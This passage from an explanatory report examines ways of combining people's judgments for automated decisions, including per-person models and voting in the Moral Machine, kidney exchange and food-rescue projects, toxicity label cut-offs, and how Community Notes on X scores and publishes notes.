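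They also prove that one comparison per person is enough to maximise average welfare. The apparent contradiction with Gölz and colleagues comes from different assumptions. Here, all the arrows have the same length, which rules out populations like the two towns, where some people care much more than others overall. The researchers also assume that each reply's value is a weighted sum of its features, and that the developer can create a pair of replies that differ in any chosen direction.

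In the same model, one comparison per person also recovers the whole distribution if people say whether their preference is strong. Many datasets already record this, so it may be the easiest improvement to adopt. But it only works if "strongly prefer" means roughly the same thing to everyone.

People can also choose the best of three replies. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) assumes that the values of replies across the population follow a bell-shaped distribution. A pairwise win rate then depends only on the average difference in value divided by its spread, so a 60 per cent win rate could mean a large average difference with a lot of disagreement, or a small one with little disagreement. Pairwise choices also cannot show whether people who like one reply tend to like another, but three-way choices can, because two replies that appeal to the same people take votes from each other.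 MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* adds that this takes many people. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also argue for three-way preferences when annotators differ.

The last option requires no extra questions because it uses the time people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. In this model, evidence for the two options builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a boundary, and the person then chooses. Evidence builds up faster when the difference in value is large. In the first town, people who need the directions would decide about two and a half times as quickly as the others on average. Giving quick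 choices more weight can therefore recover the average difference in value from a single choice per anonymous person.

This requires the drift-diffusion model to be right and everyone to have the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious. The researchers tested the method on synthetic data and on a dataset of choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. People comparing chatbot replies have to read them first, so someone who takes two minutes over two long replies may be reading slowly rather than struggling to decide. The researchers discuss adjustments for this extra time and for differences in caution, but standard datasets of chatbot comparisons do not yet record response times.

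## Modelling each person and then taking a vote

Developers can also put off combining people's preferences until a decision is needed. They fit a separate model to each person's choices. When a new case comes up, a program uses each person's model to rank the options and counts the rankings as votes. Researchers call this virtual democracy, because people train the models but take no part in the later votes.

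In the original sugar tax example, 100 such models would reproduce the two rankings, 51 of one and 49 of the other. The developer would then have to choose a voting rule openly. The hedged reply wins under Borda's rule and the direct reply wins under Copeland's, and anyone who objects can recount the same votes under another rule. Nobody can recount the votes with a pooled reward model, because its three scores do not show that people were split into two groups.

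### Averaging the models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, fitted models to 1.3 million people. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Each session has 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes. For example, the car might hit a wall and kill its passengers, or swerve into people crossing the road.

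The researchers described each outcome *x* by 23 numbers. These cover whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types of character (including pregnant women, doctors and dogs), and how many there are in total. Person *i* has a list of weights, βᵢ, and the value of an outcome to that person is βᵢ · *x*, which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The probability that the person chooses *x* over *z* is

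Φ(βᵢ · (*x* − *z*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 84 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 98 per cent. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model.

A car with failed brakes has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights in advance. The car only has to pick the outcome with the highest value under the average weights, which means the decision again depends on a single score for each outcome.

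They defend the shortcut with a theorem. The averaged model includes random noise, so it generates a distribution of rankings that can be treated as an electorate. If *x* has a higher value than *z*, any ranking with *x* above *z* is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. In such an electorate, the option with the highest value wins or ties for first under any rule that treats all voters and all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Borda and Copeland are two such rules. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other definitions of when one option dominates another, and the winner stays the same.

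But the theorem applies to the electorate after averaging, where all the "voters" share the same weights and differ only by noise, while real people also differ in their weights. Suppose 60 of 100 people favour *x* over *z* by a gap of 2, and the other 40 favour *z* by a gap of 4. If each person's model casts a vote, *x* gets about 59 per cent. But the averaged model picks *z*, because the average gap in favour of *x* is (60 × 2 − 40 × 4)/100, or −0.4.

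That result is hard to defend on the grounds that the 40 care more, because the size of a person's fitted weights depends on how predictably they choose, and predictability is a poor measure of how much someone cares. Someone who mechanically applies one simple rule can end up with larger weights than someone who agonises over every dilemma.

Averaging has one advantage besides speed, which is that removing a losing option never changes the winner, because the remaining options keep their values. A Borda vote among the individual models would not guarantee this, as the refusals in the sugar tax example showed.

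The researchers checked how often the shortcut changed the result. On 3,000 test cases, they compared the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner, which they estimated from rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. Averaging seldom changed the result on this dataset, though the exceptions are presumably the contested cases. Because both methods used the same fitted models, the comparison cannot show whether those models represented people well. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen.

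### Public opinion as a tie-breaker

Another well-known system also uses a single score, but for a narrower range of decisions. A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two pairs can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient, and longer cycles are also possible. In the United States, the United Kingdom and several other countries, algorithms search for the best set of swaps. Sometimes different sets allow the same number of transplants, so the algorithm needs a way to choose who gets a kidney.

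Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 100 online participants which patient attributes a policy should consider. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers gave each attribute two possible values: patients were either 30 or 70 years old, had either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems. Another 289 participants then compared all eight resulting profiles in pairs.

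The researchers pooled these 8,092 choices and fitted one Bradley-Terry score to each profile, without modelling each participant or taking a vote. In their version, the ratio of two profiles' scores gives the odds that a participant picks the first over the second. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank had a score of 1, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer had a score of 0.0028.

The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Then, among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it picks the one whose recipients have the highest total score. The researchers limited the scores to breaking ties because participants had compared patients only in pairs. The top profile's score is about 361 times the bottom one's because nearly everyone picked the first over the second. This doesn't mean that saving one patient with the top profile is worth as much as saving 361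 with the bottom one.

In simulations, about 62 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. But when the algorithm used the scores, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Nearly all of this difference came from pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those with a type O patient, because the other pairs usually found a match anyway.

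Public opinion can therefore change which of the hard-to-match patients get a kidney, but it cannot deliberately reduce the total number of transplants. If people would rather save one 30-year-old than two 70-year-olds, they have no way to express that preference. Most people would probably accept this limit, but the researchers set it themselves, so it is an addition by this report's definition.

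Even a tie-break can depend on the exact scores. Suppose the algorithm has to choose between saving the patients ranked first and last and those ranked second and third. With the fitted scores, the first pair has the higher total, 1.003 to 0.340. The researchers also tried evenly spaced scores in the same order, which would give the second pair the higher total, 1.997 to 1.993. In the simulations, the two sets of scores led to very similar matches, so such cases were apparently too rare to have much effect.

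The minority still has no say under the pooled score. Some participants preferred a heavy drinker to someone who rarely drank, but in a tie between two otherwise identical young patients, the algorithm always saves the one who rarely drank. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) replaces the fixed scores with a distribution of opinions. It assumes that people's weights for age, drinking and cancer follow a multivariate normal distribution, and estimates the distribution's averages, spreads and correlations from the same survey. Each time a new pair joins the exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights at random and uses it to decide who receives that pair's donated kidney.

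This is in effect a lottery over opinions, where common opinions are drawn often and rare ones occasionally. Freedman evaluated it by checking where the ranking drawn for each donation placed the recipient's profile, from 1 (best) to 8.

| Algorithm | Median of average ranks over 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Random opinions | 3.24 |
| One pooled score | 3.66 |
| No priorities | 4.06 |

The total number of matches hardly changed. But the test favours the new method, because it scores each donation against the randomly drawn opinion that only this method is designed to satisfy. The test also doesn't show whether a lottery over opinions is a fair way to allocate kidneys. A heavy drinker gets a better chance than under the pooled score, but another patient may miss out on a kidney because the algorithm drew an unusual set of weights.

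### Letting people check their own model

The people whose judgments these models represent never saw them, but participants in a project with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh, could inspect their own models and reject them. The organisation matches surplus food from shops and other donors with recipients such as food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. Its staff had been choosing the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20 per cent of recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the places with the greatest need could mean longer drives for volunteers.

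Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, recruited 23 participants from the staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors, and 15 completed all the individual sessions over a year. Participants first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. The researchers fitted a linear model to each person's answers, much as Noothigattu and colleagues had done.

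Participants then wrote explicit rules by giving points to each factor. Many later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the first model. Finally, they compared the two models without being told which was which. A researcher showed them graphs of both, along with the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answers.

Ten of the 15 chose the trained model and five chose their written rules. Many of the ten had built the trained model last, so it reflected their current thinking. Others found that it balanced the factors more subtly than their own rules, whose scores often jumped at a certain point. Four of the five who chose their rules did so because they handled the factors better. A trained model could, for example, give steadily more weight to larger organisations when its owner did not want that.

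The fifth person distrusted his own answers. He thought a policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case decisions, so he chose his rules even though they matched only 76 per cent of his answers on a new set of 50 questions, while the trained model matched 90 per cent. For the 14 participants with complete results, the trained models matched 83 per cent of answers on average and the rules 78 per cent, but the rules did better for three people. For one volunteer, the trained model matched only 56 per cent, barely better than guessing, while her rules matched 80 per cent.

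Accuracy on such questions is therefore an incomplete test of whether a model represents someone. The two methods also affected what people thought about. Many participants found the comparisons emotional because they brought real organisations to mind, while one volunteer described writing rules as "robotic". That volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. Her first answers would have accurately recorded a view that she dropped after thinking about it.

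For each donation, every participant's chosen model ranks all possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by Borda's rule. All but one participant thought that some groups should have more influence than others. Lee and colleagues averaged their suggestions and split each group's share equally among its members. The last column below is calculated as if only the 15 people who finished had a vote.

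| Group | Share of votes | People who finished | Votes per person, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 5 | 4.8 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 5 | 3.8 |
| Donors | 11% | 2 | 5.5 |

Nearly everyone, including the donors, thought donors should have the least influence. Yet each donor has more votes than each recipient, because so few donors finished. The people who eat the food have no votes of their own, because the researchers reasoned that they had little experience of the delivery process and that staff at recipient organisations could speak for them.

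The system shows the top 12 recipients to a dispatcher, who makes the final decision. It also shows how each group of participants ranked each recipient, so the dispatcher can see, for example, that volunteers dislike an option that recipients favour. On past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers without making transport less efficient.

### Choosing the jury

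In the food project, participants helped decide how much each group's votes should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) leaves this choice to whoever operates the system. It covers tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where annotators often disagree. A neural network learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The operator specifies the jury's makeup, such as how many jurors should be women or Black. The system then picks matching annotators, predicts their verdicts and combines them.

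Suppose a fifth of the annotators belong to a group that a comment insults. The network predicts that 80 per cent of this group would call the comment toxic, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. On a jury with the same mix of people as the dataset, 40 per cent would vote "toxic", so the comment stays up. If half the jurors come from the insulted group, the same predictions about individual annotators give 55 per cent, and the comment comes down.

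In a field evaluation, the juries that practitioners put together changed 14 per cent of classifications. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better, since there was no agreed standard for judging them. A conventional classifier also depends on a particular group of people, the annotators its developer happened to hire, but jury learning makes the group's composition visible and allows others to object to it. An operator could still try several juries and keep the one that gives the most convenient answer, so the public would need to see how the operator chose it.

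### Several reward models for one chatbot

For chatbots, it is harder to fit a model to each person because typical datasets contain only a few choices per annotator. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of reward models that together reproduce the population's disagreements. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of replies *y* and *z*,

share of reward models that score *y* above *z* = share of people who prefer *y* to *z*.

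For the sugar tax question, two reward models are enough to give the correct split for all three pairs, which a single Bradley-Terry reward model cannot do. One follows the majority's ranking and has 51 per cent of the weight, and the other follows the minority's ranking and has 49 per cent.

The researchers prove that a small set can be approximately calibrated even for a large and varied population. Random sampling gives some idea why. If a developer picked 25 people at random and copied each person's ranking, the split for any given pair would typically be within about 10 percentage points of the population's true split, or within about 5 points with 100 people.

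The method needs only the split of annotators' choices on each pair, not a record of who made each choice. But different sets of opinions can produce the same splits. Every pair of the three replies splits evenly if half the population has one ranking and half has the reverse, and also if all six possible rankings are equally common. A calibrated set could therefore be wrong about whether the population is divided into two opposed camps.

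It is also unclear how the developer should then use the reward models. The developer could train a separate version of the chatbot on each one and pick a version at random for each user, which would preserve the disagreement in the chatbot's behaviour. Alternatively, the reward models could vote on candidate replies, which would settle the disagreement with a voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues had similarly suggested summarising everyone's weights in the Moral Machine as a few models instead of one, and pointed out that their theorem about voting rules would then no longer apply.

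A language model can also simulate a particular person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the simulation gets about 68 per cent right.

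A simulated participant can judge a whole chatbot reply, whereas a list of weights covers only the features its designers chose in advance. But if the interview did not cover a subject, the language model has to guess from what it has learned about similar people. If its guesses are much the same for everyone, 1,000 simulated votes on that subject are closer to one guess repeated than to the views of 1,000 people.

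### Fourteen answers and 23 weights

Each Moral Machine user gave about 14 answers, but each user's model had 23 weights. If the 14 dilemmas are different enough from one another, many sets of weights will fit every answer perfectly but predict different answers to the next dilemma. As with scores fitted to majority labels, the size of the weights then depends on when the software stops or on any penalty it applies. The averaged model gives more influence to people with larger weights, so the stopping point or penalty could affect whom the car hits.

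Noothigattu and colleagues tested the effect of sparse data by using artificial voters whose true weights they knew. The table shows how often the fitted and true models gave the same winner from five options.

| | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 features | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

These tests used only 20 voters, and the result improved with 40, so having more voters makes up for some of the errors in individual models, but only if the models err in different directions.

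Noothigattu and colleagues also mention later work by Kim and others, who assumed that everyone's weights came from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's weights. This improved predictions on the Moral Machine data, but it also pulls the estimates for people with unusual views towards the average, especially if they have answered few questions. Jury learning and simulated participants borrow information in a similar way. A person who disagrees with most people like them may therefore have a model that votes with the majority, which defeats the purpose of modelling them separately.

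### Answers that change

More questions help only if people answer them consistently. For *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) held ten sessions over two weeks in which they asked participants the same questions about who should receive a kidney. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. They changed their answers more often when they found a decision difficult or took longer over it.

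If someone departs from their usual answer to a hard question 15 per cent of the time, even a perfect model of their usual views will match only 85 per cent of their answers. The effect on the vote may be small. If everyone in a population split 51 to 49 departed from their usual answer this often, the expected split would be 50.7 to 49.3, so a very large electorate would still choose the right winner. In a small electorate, these departures are more likely to change the result. In the food project, one employee's model has about 15 of the 100 votes, so a few careless answers in its training data could affect many donations.

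Some changes in people's answers are improvements. The volunteer who decided that size should not matter had good reason to answer differently the second time. If a developer treated her change as noise and averaged her old and new answers, her model would keep half of a preference she had rejected.

### What the models can take into account

A model of a person's judgments can use only the features its designers include. The Moral Machine's features include gender and profession, which many people think should not decide who lives, but omit the probability and severity of an injury. A person who thinks the car should minimise expected harm cannot express this, and someone who wants it to ignore gender has to balance their answers carefully enough for the fitted weight on gender to be close to zero.

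Freedman and colleagues let the public suggest which features of patients to consider, and left out race because most participants did not consider it acceptable. But their survey gave age as an example, and age then came up most often, with 80 mentions in favour. The researchers admit that the example probably influenced people. They also chose drinking alcohol to represent health-related behaviour and skin cancer in remission to represent general health. Participants gave more weight to the drinking than to the cancer, but they might have reacted differently to fizzy drinks and a more dangerous cancer.

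Leaving out a feature can also protect people. Lee and colleagues did not show participants the addresses or types of recipient organisations, because these might have hinted at the race, gender or age of the people served. As with rubric items, though, other features such as local income can still give a model some of the same information.

### Consent to a proxy

The food project's participants knew what their models were for, and could retrain them or replace them with their own rules. Visitors to the Moral Machine had far less control. The website's original purpose was to study how people make moral decisions, and the researchers only later realised that they could use the answers to automate those decisions. Someone who spent a few minutes on the dilemmas out of curiosity may not want a model of those answers to help decide whom a car kills. The same goes for annotators who were paid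 to label comments and may now be modelled as jurors without knowing it.

People who know that their answers will become votes have a reason to answer strategically. Suppose the manager of a small food pantry would honestly rank a large pantry second for most donations. If the manager answered as if large organisations deserved nothing, the manager's model would rank the large pantry lower, which would improve the small pantry's chances under Borda's rule. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* leaves this kind of manipulation to future research.

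One safeguard would be to show people how their models voted on a sample of real cases and let them correct the votes or withdraw. This would also let organisers check whether the votes still matched the answers people gave when nothing was at stake. It is practical for a food charity with models of 15 people, but organisers who have modelled 1.3 million anonymous website visitors may have no way to contact most of them.

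## Turning fitted scores into yes-or-no decisions

A forum's moderation filter has to leave each comment up or take it down, so a fitted score is not enough. Its developers usually need one cut-off before training, to turn the annotators' split votes into a label, and another after training, to turn the classifier's score into an action.

### From split votes to a label

Suppose ten annotators read each comment, and the developers label a comment "toxic" if more than half of the annotators call it toxic. A comment that four annotators call toxic then gets the same label as one that nobody calls toxic. As with majority labels in reward models, the training data no longer show that anyone objected.

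The label can also depend on who is on the panel. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes two similar sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different annotators. Most of the first panel find the phrase offensive and most of the second do not, so the sentences get opposite labels. If 45 per cent of people find a phrase offensive and each sentence goes to five random annotators, about 41 per cent of panels will have a majority who find it offensive. Two sentences with that phrase will then get opposite labels nearly half the time.

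A classifier trained on such labels estimates the probability that most of a panel would call a comment toxic. This differs from the share of people who find the comment toxic, because taking a majority exaggerates the larger side's lead. If 75 per cent of people find it toxic, a majority of five random annotators will too 90 per cent of the time, so an ideal classifier gives the comment a score of 0.9. If 40 per cent do, more than half of ten random annotators will find it toxic only 17 per cent of the time.

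Real scores can also be a poor guide to opinion. When Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, rated content 90 per cent likely to be toxic, only half of the participants in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* agreed.

### The cost of each kind of error

Let *p* be the probability that a comment is toxic, *F* the cost of a false alarm (removing a harmless comment) and *M* the cost of a miss (leaving a toxic one up). If correct decisions cost nothing, removing the comment has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Removal is cheaper when

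(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which means *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If 1,000 comments each have a 30 per cent chance of being toxic, removing them all would produce about 700 false alarms. Leaving them all up would produce about 300 misses, which are as bad as 1,200 false alarms. The filter should therefore remove them, even though most are harmless.

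How bad a false alarm is relative to a miss is a value judgment. Researchers can estimate how many people leave a forum after abuse, but that doesn't determine how many harmless remarks it is worth deleting to keep them. The annotators didn't decide this either, since they said only whether a comment was toxic. A platform that picks a cut-off of 0.9 because it sounds cautious is in effect treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss.

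Organisers could ask the public how many harmless comments they would accept losing to get rid of one toxic comment. An answer of four corresponds to a cut-off of 0.2, because comments with exactly that score include four harmless ones for every toxic one. Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 4, 9 and 99. Their average answer is 23, which gives a cut-off of 0.04, but converting each answer to a cut-off before averaging gives 0.23. The median gives 0.2 either way, which is another argument for using it, as Bachmann and colleagues suggest for limits of this kind.

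However, using majority labels as the first cut-off can make the second give the wrong decision. Suppose 40 per cent of readers find a comment toxic, and the forum counts a miss for each of them and a false alarm for everyone else. The relevant *p* is then 0.4, which is above the cut-off of a fifth, so the comment should come down. But an ideal classifier trained on majority labels from panels of ten gives the comment a score of 0.17, so it stays up. To remove everything that more than a fifth of readers find toxic, the developers would have to lower the cut-off on this classifier's score to about 0.006. Scores that small are hard to estimate accurately.

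### Noise and real disagreement

One defence of majority labels is that annotators make mistakes. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) separated such mistakes from stable differences of opinion. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), they checked how consistently each annotator labelled the same kind of language. Calling similar insults toxic one day and harmless the next is noise, but an annotator who always calls them toxic is expressing an opinion, even if it is an unusual one.

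A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose annotators depart from their own stable opinion 10 per cent of the time. If nobody really finds a comment toxic, about 10 per cent of its labels will still be "toxic". If 40 per cent of people do, the figure will be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42 per cent. Given the observed share *q* and the error rate *e*, one can work back to the stable share:

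(*q* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

For the second comment this gives 0.32/0.8, or 40 per cent, so correcting for noise hardly reduces the disagreement.

The researchers then compared classifiers' predictions with each annotator's stable opinion instead of with one combined label. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. On a toxicity task, the change in comparison lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.73.

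The classifier itself had not changed. If 60 per cent of people find a comment harmless and 40 per cent find it toxic, a single verdict can match at most 60 per cent of them. The study tested classifiers from 2021. Later ones may well predict majority labels better, but that limit applies to any system that gives everyone the same answer.

### Training on the whole split

Developers can skip the label cut-off and train on the split itself. With a soft label, the comment that four out of ten people called toxic enters the training data as 0.4. If the classifier gives it a score *s*, the usual loss is

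−(0.4 × ln *s* + 0.6 × ln(1 − *s*)),

which is lowest when *s* is 0.4. Another approach is disaggregated training, in which the comment appears ten times, four times as toxic and six times as harmless. The total loss is then exactly ten times the soft-label loss, so the best score is again 0.4. The main difference is that comments with more annotators count for more.

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (2026) tested 14 training methods on six datasets, and these two performed best. They beat more elaborate methods that directly optimised the study's new measures of agreement. The developers still need a cut-off for acting on a comment, but a comment that offends 40 per cent of people now scores above one that offends nobody.

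A score of 0.4 does not show who objected. The objectors could be scattered through the population or include nearly everyone in the group the comment insults. *Learning Subjective Label Distributions via Sociocultural Descriptors* (Parappan and Henao, 2025) takes annotators' social and cultural backgrounds into account when predicting toxicity labels. Jury learning goes further and predicts each annotator's verdict.

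Comparisons need different treatment because they order items without giving a scale on which to place a cut-off. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) get the scale from a model. They combine people's comparisons into one ranking, then change the model's scores as little as possible to match that ranking.

Suppose people rank comments A, B and C from mildest to worst, but a model scores them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.16. The scores of B and C are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.23. A cut-off of 0.2 now removes both B and C, instead of only B.

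Xie and colleagues designed this method for questions with a true but hidden answer, such as how tiring a delivery route is, and they give more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. If the method were used to judge toxicity, it could give less weight to annotators who consistently hold a minority opinion, because it could mistake their disagreement for unreliability.

### How Community Notes scores a note

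Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, also fits a model to people's judgments and then applies a cut-off. Contributors write notes to correct posts or add context, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

The system began with a cut-off on the raw votes, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe. It counted a note as helpful if at least 84 per cent of raters did. A group with enough raters could therefore get its own notes published. In February 2022, the company replaced this rule with a model that predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*:

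predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency and *i*ₙ is the note's general helpfulness. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. The software estimates these positions from which raters tend to rate the same notes alike, so nobody has to state their politics.

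The fitting minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large parameter values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for μ and the two *i* terms and 0.03 for the *f* terms. Explaining a rating by viewpoint therefore adds less to the penalty than explaining it by helpfulness, so a note gets a high *i*ₙ only if raters support it more than their viewpoints predict.

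Suppose 90 raters are at +1 and 10 are at −1, all equally lenient, and μ is 0.2. With this many ratings, the penalties barely affect the result.

| | Helpful, raters at +1 | Helpful, raters at −1 | Helpful overall | *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.3 |
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.6 |

For note A, the model has to predict 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so μ + *i*ₙ is the midpoint, 0.5, and the viewpoint term accounts for the rest. The cut-off for publication is an *i*ₙ of 0.4. Note A now fails and note B passes, the reverse of what would have happened under the old 84 per cent rule.

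*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) confirms the 0.4 cut-off and adds that a note scoring below −0.05 counts as not helpful. The note's author and the raters who called it helpful can then receive negative feedback, which gives raters some reason to guess what others will say instead of giving their own opinion. X's current system has further checks, including a limit on how far a note's factor can be from zero.

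X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the decisions. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7 per cent of note statuses. But outsiders can't derive the 0.4 cut-off from the cost rule, because *i*ₙ is not a probability. To derive it, X would need to know how often notes with a given *i*ₙ turn out to be wrong, and how bad it is to publish a wrong note or withhold a right one.

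The new rule may also have changed how people rate. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch and found that raters divided less neatly into two opposing camps, although a larger share of their interactions was negative. Ten independent evaluators gave a sample of the later notes higher marks on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Other things on the platform changed at the same time, so the comparison does not prove that the new rule caused these differences.

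### Notes that miss the cut-off

Using data from June 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that X had published 10.85 per cent of the 2.3 million notes with enough ratings to score. The share depends heavily on the topic.

| Topic | Share of notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
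| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful had been broadly declining since May 2024. Some of the unpublished notes are presumably bad, but the rule also withholds accurate notes on divisive subjects, because raters who dislike a correction can stop it by disagreeing.

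In October 2026, the watchdog NewsGuard checked 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the US midterm elections. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that 176 had no published note. One of these presented a judge's extension of voting hours in Dallas County as proof of fraud and had stayed up without a note for more than seven months. The figures do not separate posts whose proposed notes missed the cut-off from posts for which nobody wrote a note.

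Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes a false claim that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. Contributors proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts about it, and about 2 per cent had reached helpful status when the bot's builder checked. Contributors can write fewer notes if too few of their earlier ones succeed. To keep enough of its notes succeeding, the bot started writing about health, and its notes on harmless topics such as body odour did well.

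Another limitation is that the model places viewpoints on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it with more dimensions. Adding one viewpoint axis reduced the typical error on ratings not used in the fitting from 0.377 to 0.309, a second reduced it to 0.290, and a third made almost no difference. They interpret the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions.

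Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those with the least disagreement on the second axis and 11.7 per cent of those with the most. Adding the second axis to the model would not by itself get the unpublished notes published, because their *i*ₙ is low with or without it. X would have to decide whether to publish notes that unite left and right but divide people who trust health agencies from people who do not.

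Lowering the cut-off would publish more notes. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, warns in its *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) that trust in the programme could erode if notes appeared more often.

### Notes that arrive late or disappear

Most published notes appear too late to do the most good. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) found that a displayed note reduced later reposts by 62 per cent on average. But half of the reposts in a post's first 36 hours came within 5.75 hours, and only 13.5 per cent of helpful notes appeared by then. If every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by an estimated 53 per cent.

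The cut-off accounts for only part of this delay. For health-related posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note, and another 7.2 hours before the ratings produced a verdict. A lower cut-off could shorten only the second wait. Nearly 88 per cent of these health notes never got a verdict.

X also notifies people who interacted with a post before its note appeared. In July 2026, Musk announced that they would get a direct message too (Engadget, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, 2026). These notifications may correct what people believe, but they can't undo reposts made before the note appeared.

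A published note can also fall back below the cut-off, since the software keeps updating its score. Chuai and colleagues found that 13,202 of 43,782 displayed notes, or 30.2 per cent, later lost their helpful status. Displaying a note brought a surge of new ratings. Contributors with views similar to the author's became more supportive, while those with opposing views rated the note down. The decision to display a note therefore influenced the ratings used to decide whether it stayed up. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company's own version, which works on a similar principle, limits this by locking a published note's status after two weeks.

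Very small differences in score can matter near the cut-off for publishing a note. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) found that 15.8 per cent of posts whose notes scored between 0.40 and 0.41, just above the cut-off, had been deleted. The figure was 8.6 per cent for posts whose notes scored between 0.38 and 0.39, just below it. Notes that close in score are probably similar in quality, so most of the difference is likely due to the higher-scoring notes being published.

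### Warnings and graded ranking

A platform can soften the effect of a cut-off by choosing a milder action. Meta's notes are labels, and Meta states that they do not limit who can see a post or how widely people can share it. A mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken removal, so a platform can apply labels at lower scores than it would require for removals.

Suppose again that a false removal costs 1 and a miss costs 4. A warning on a harmless comment costs 0.1, and a warning on a toxic one prevents half the harm. The expected costs are then

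- 4*p* for leaving the comment alone,
- 0.1 × (1 − *p*) + 2*p* for a warning,
- 1 − *p* for removal.

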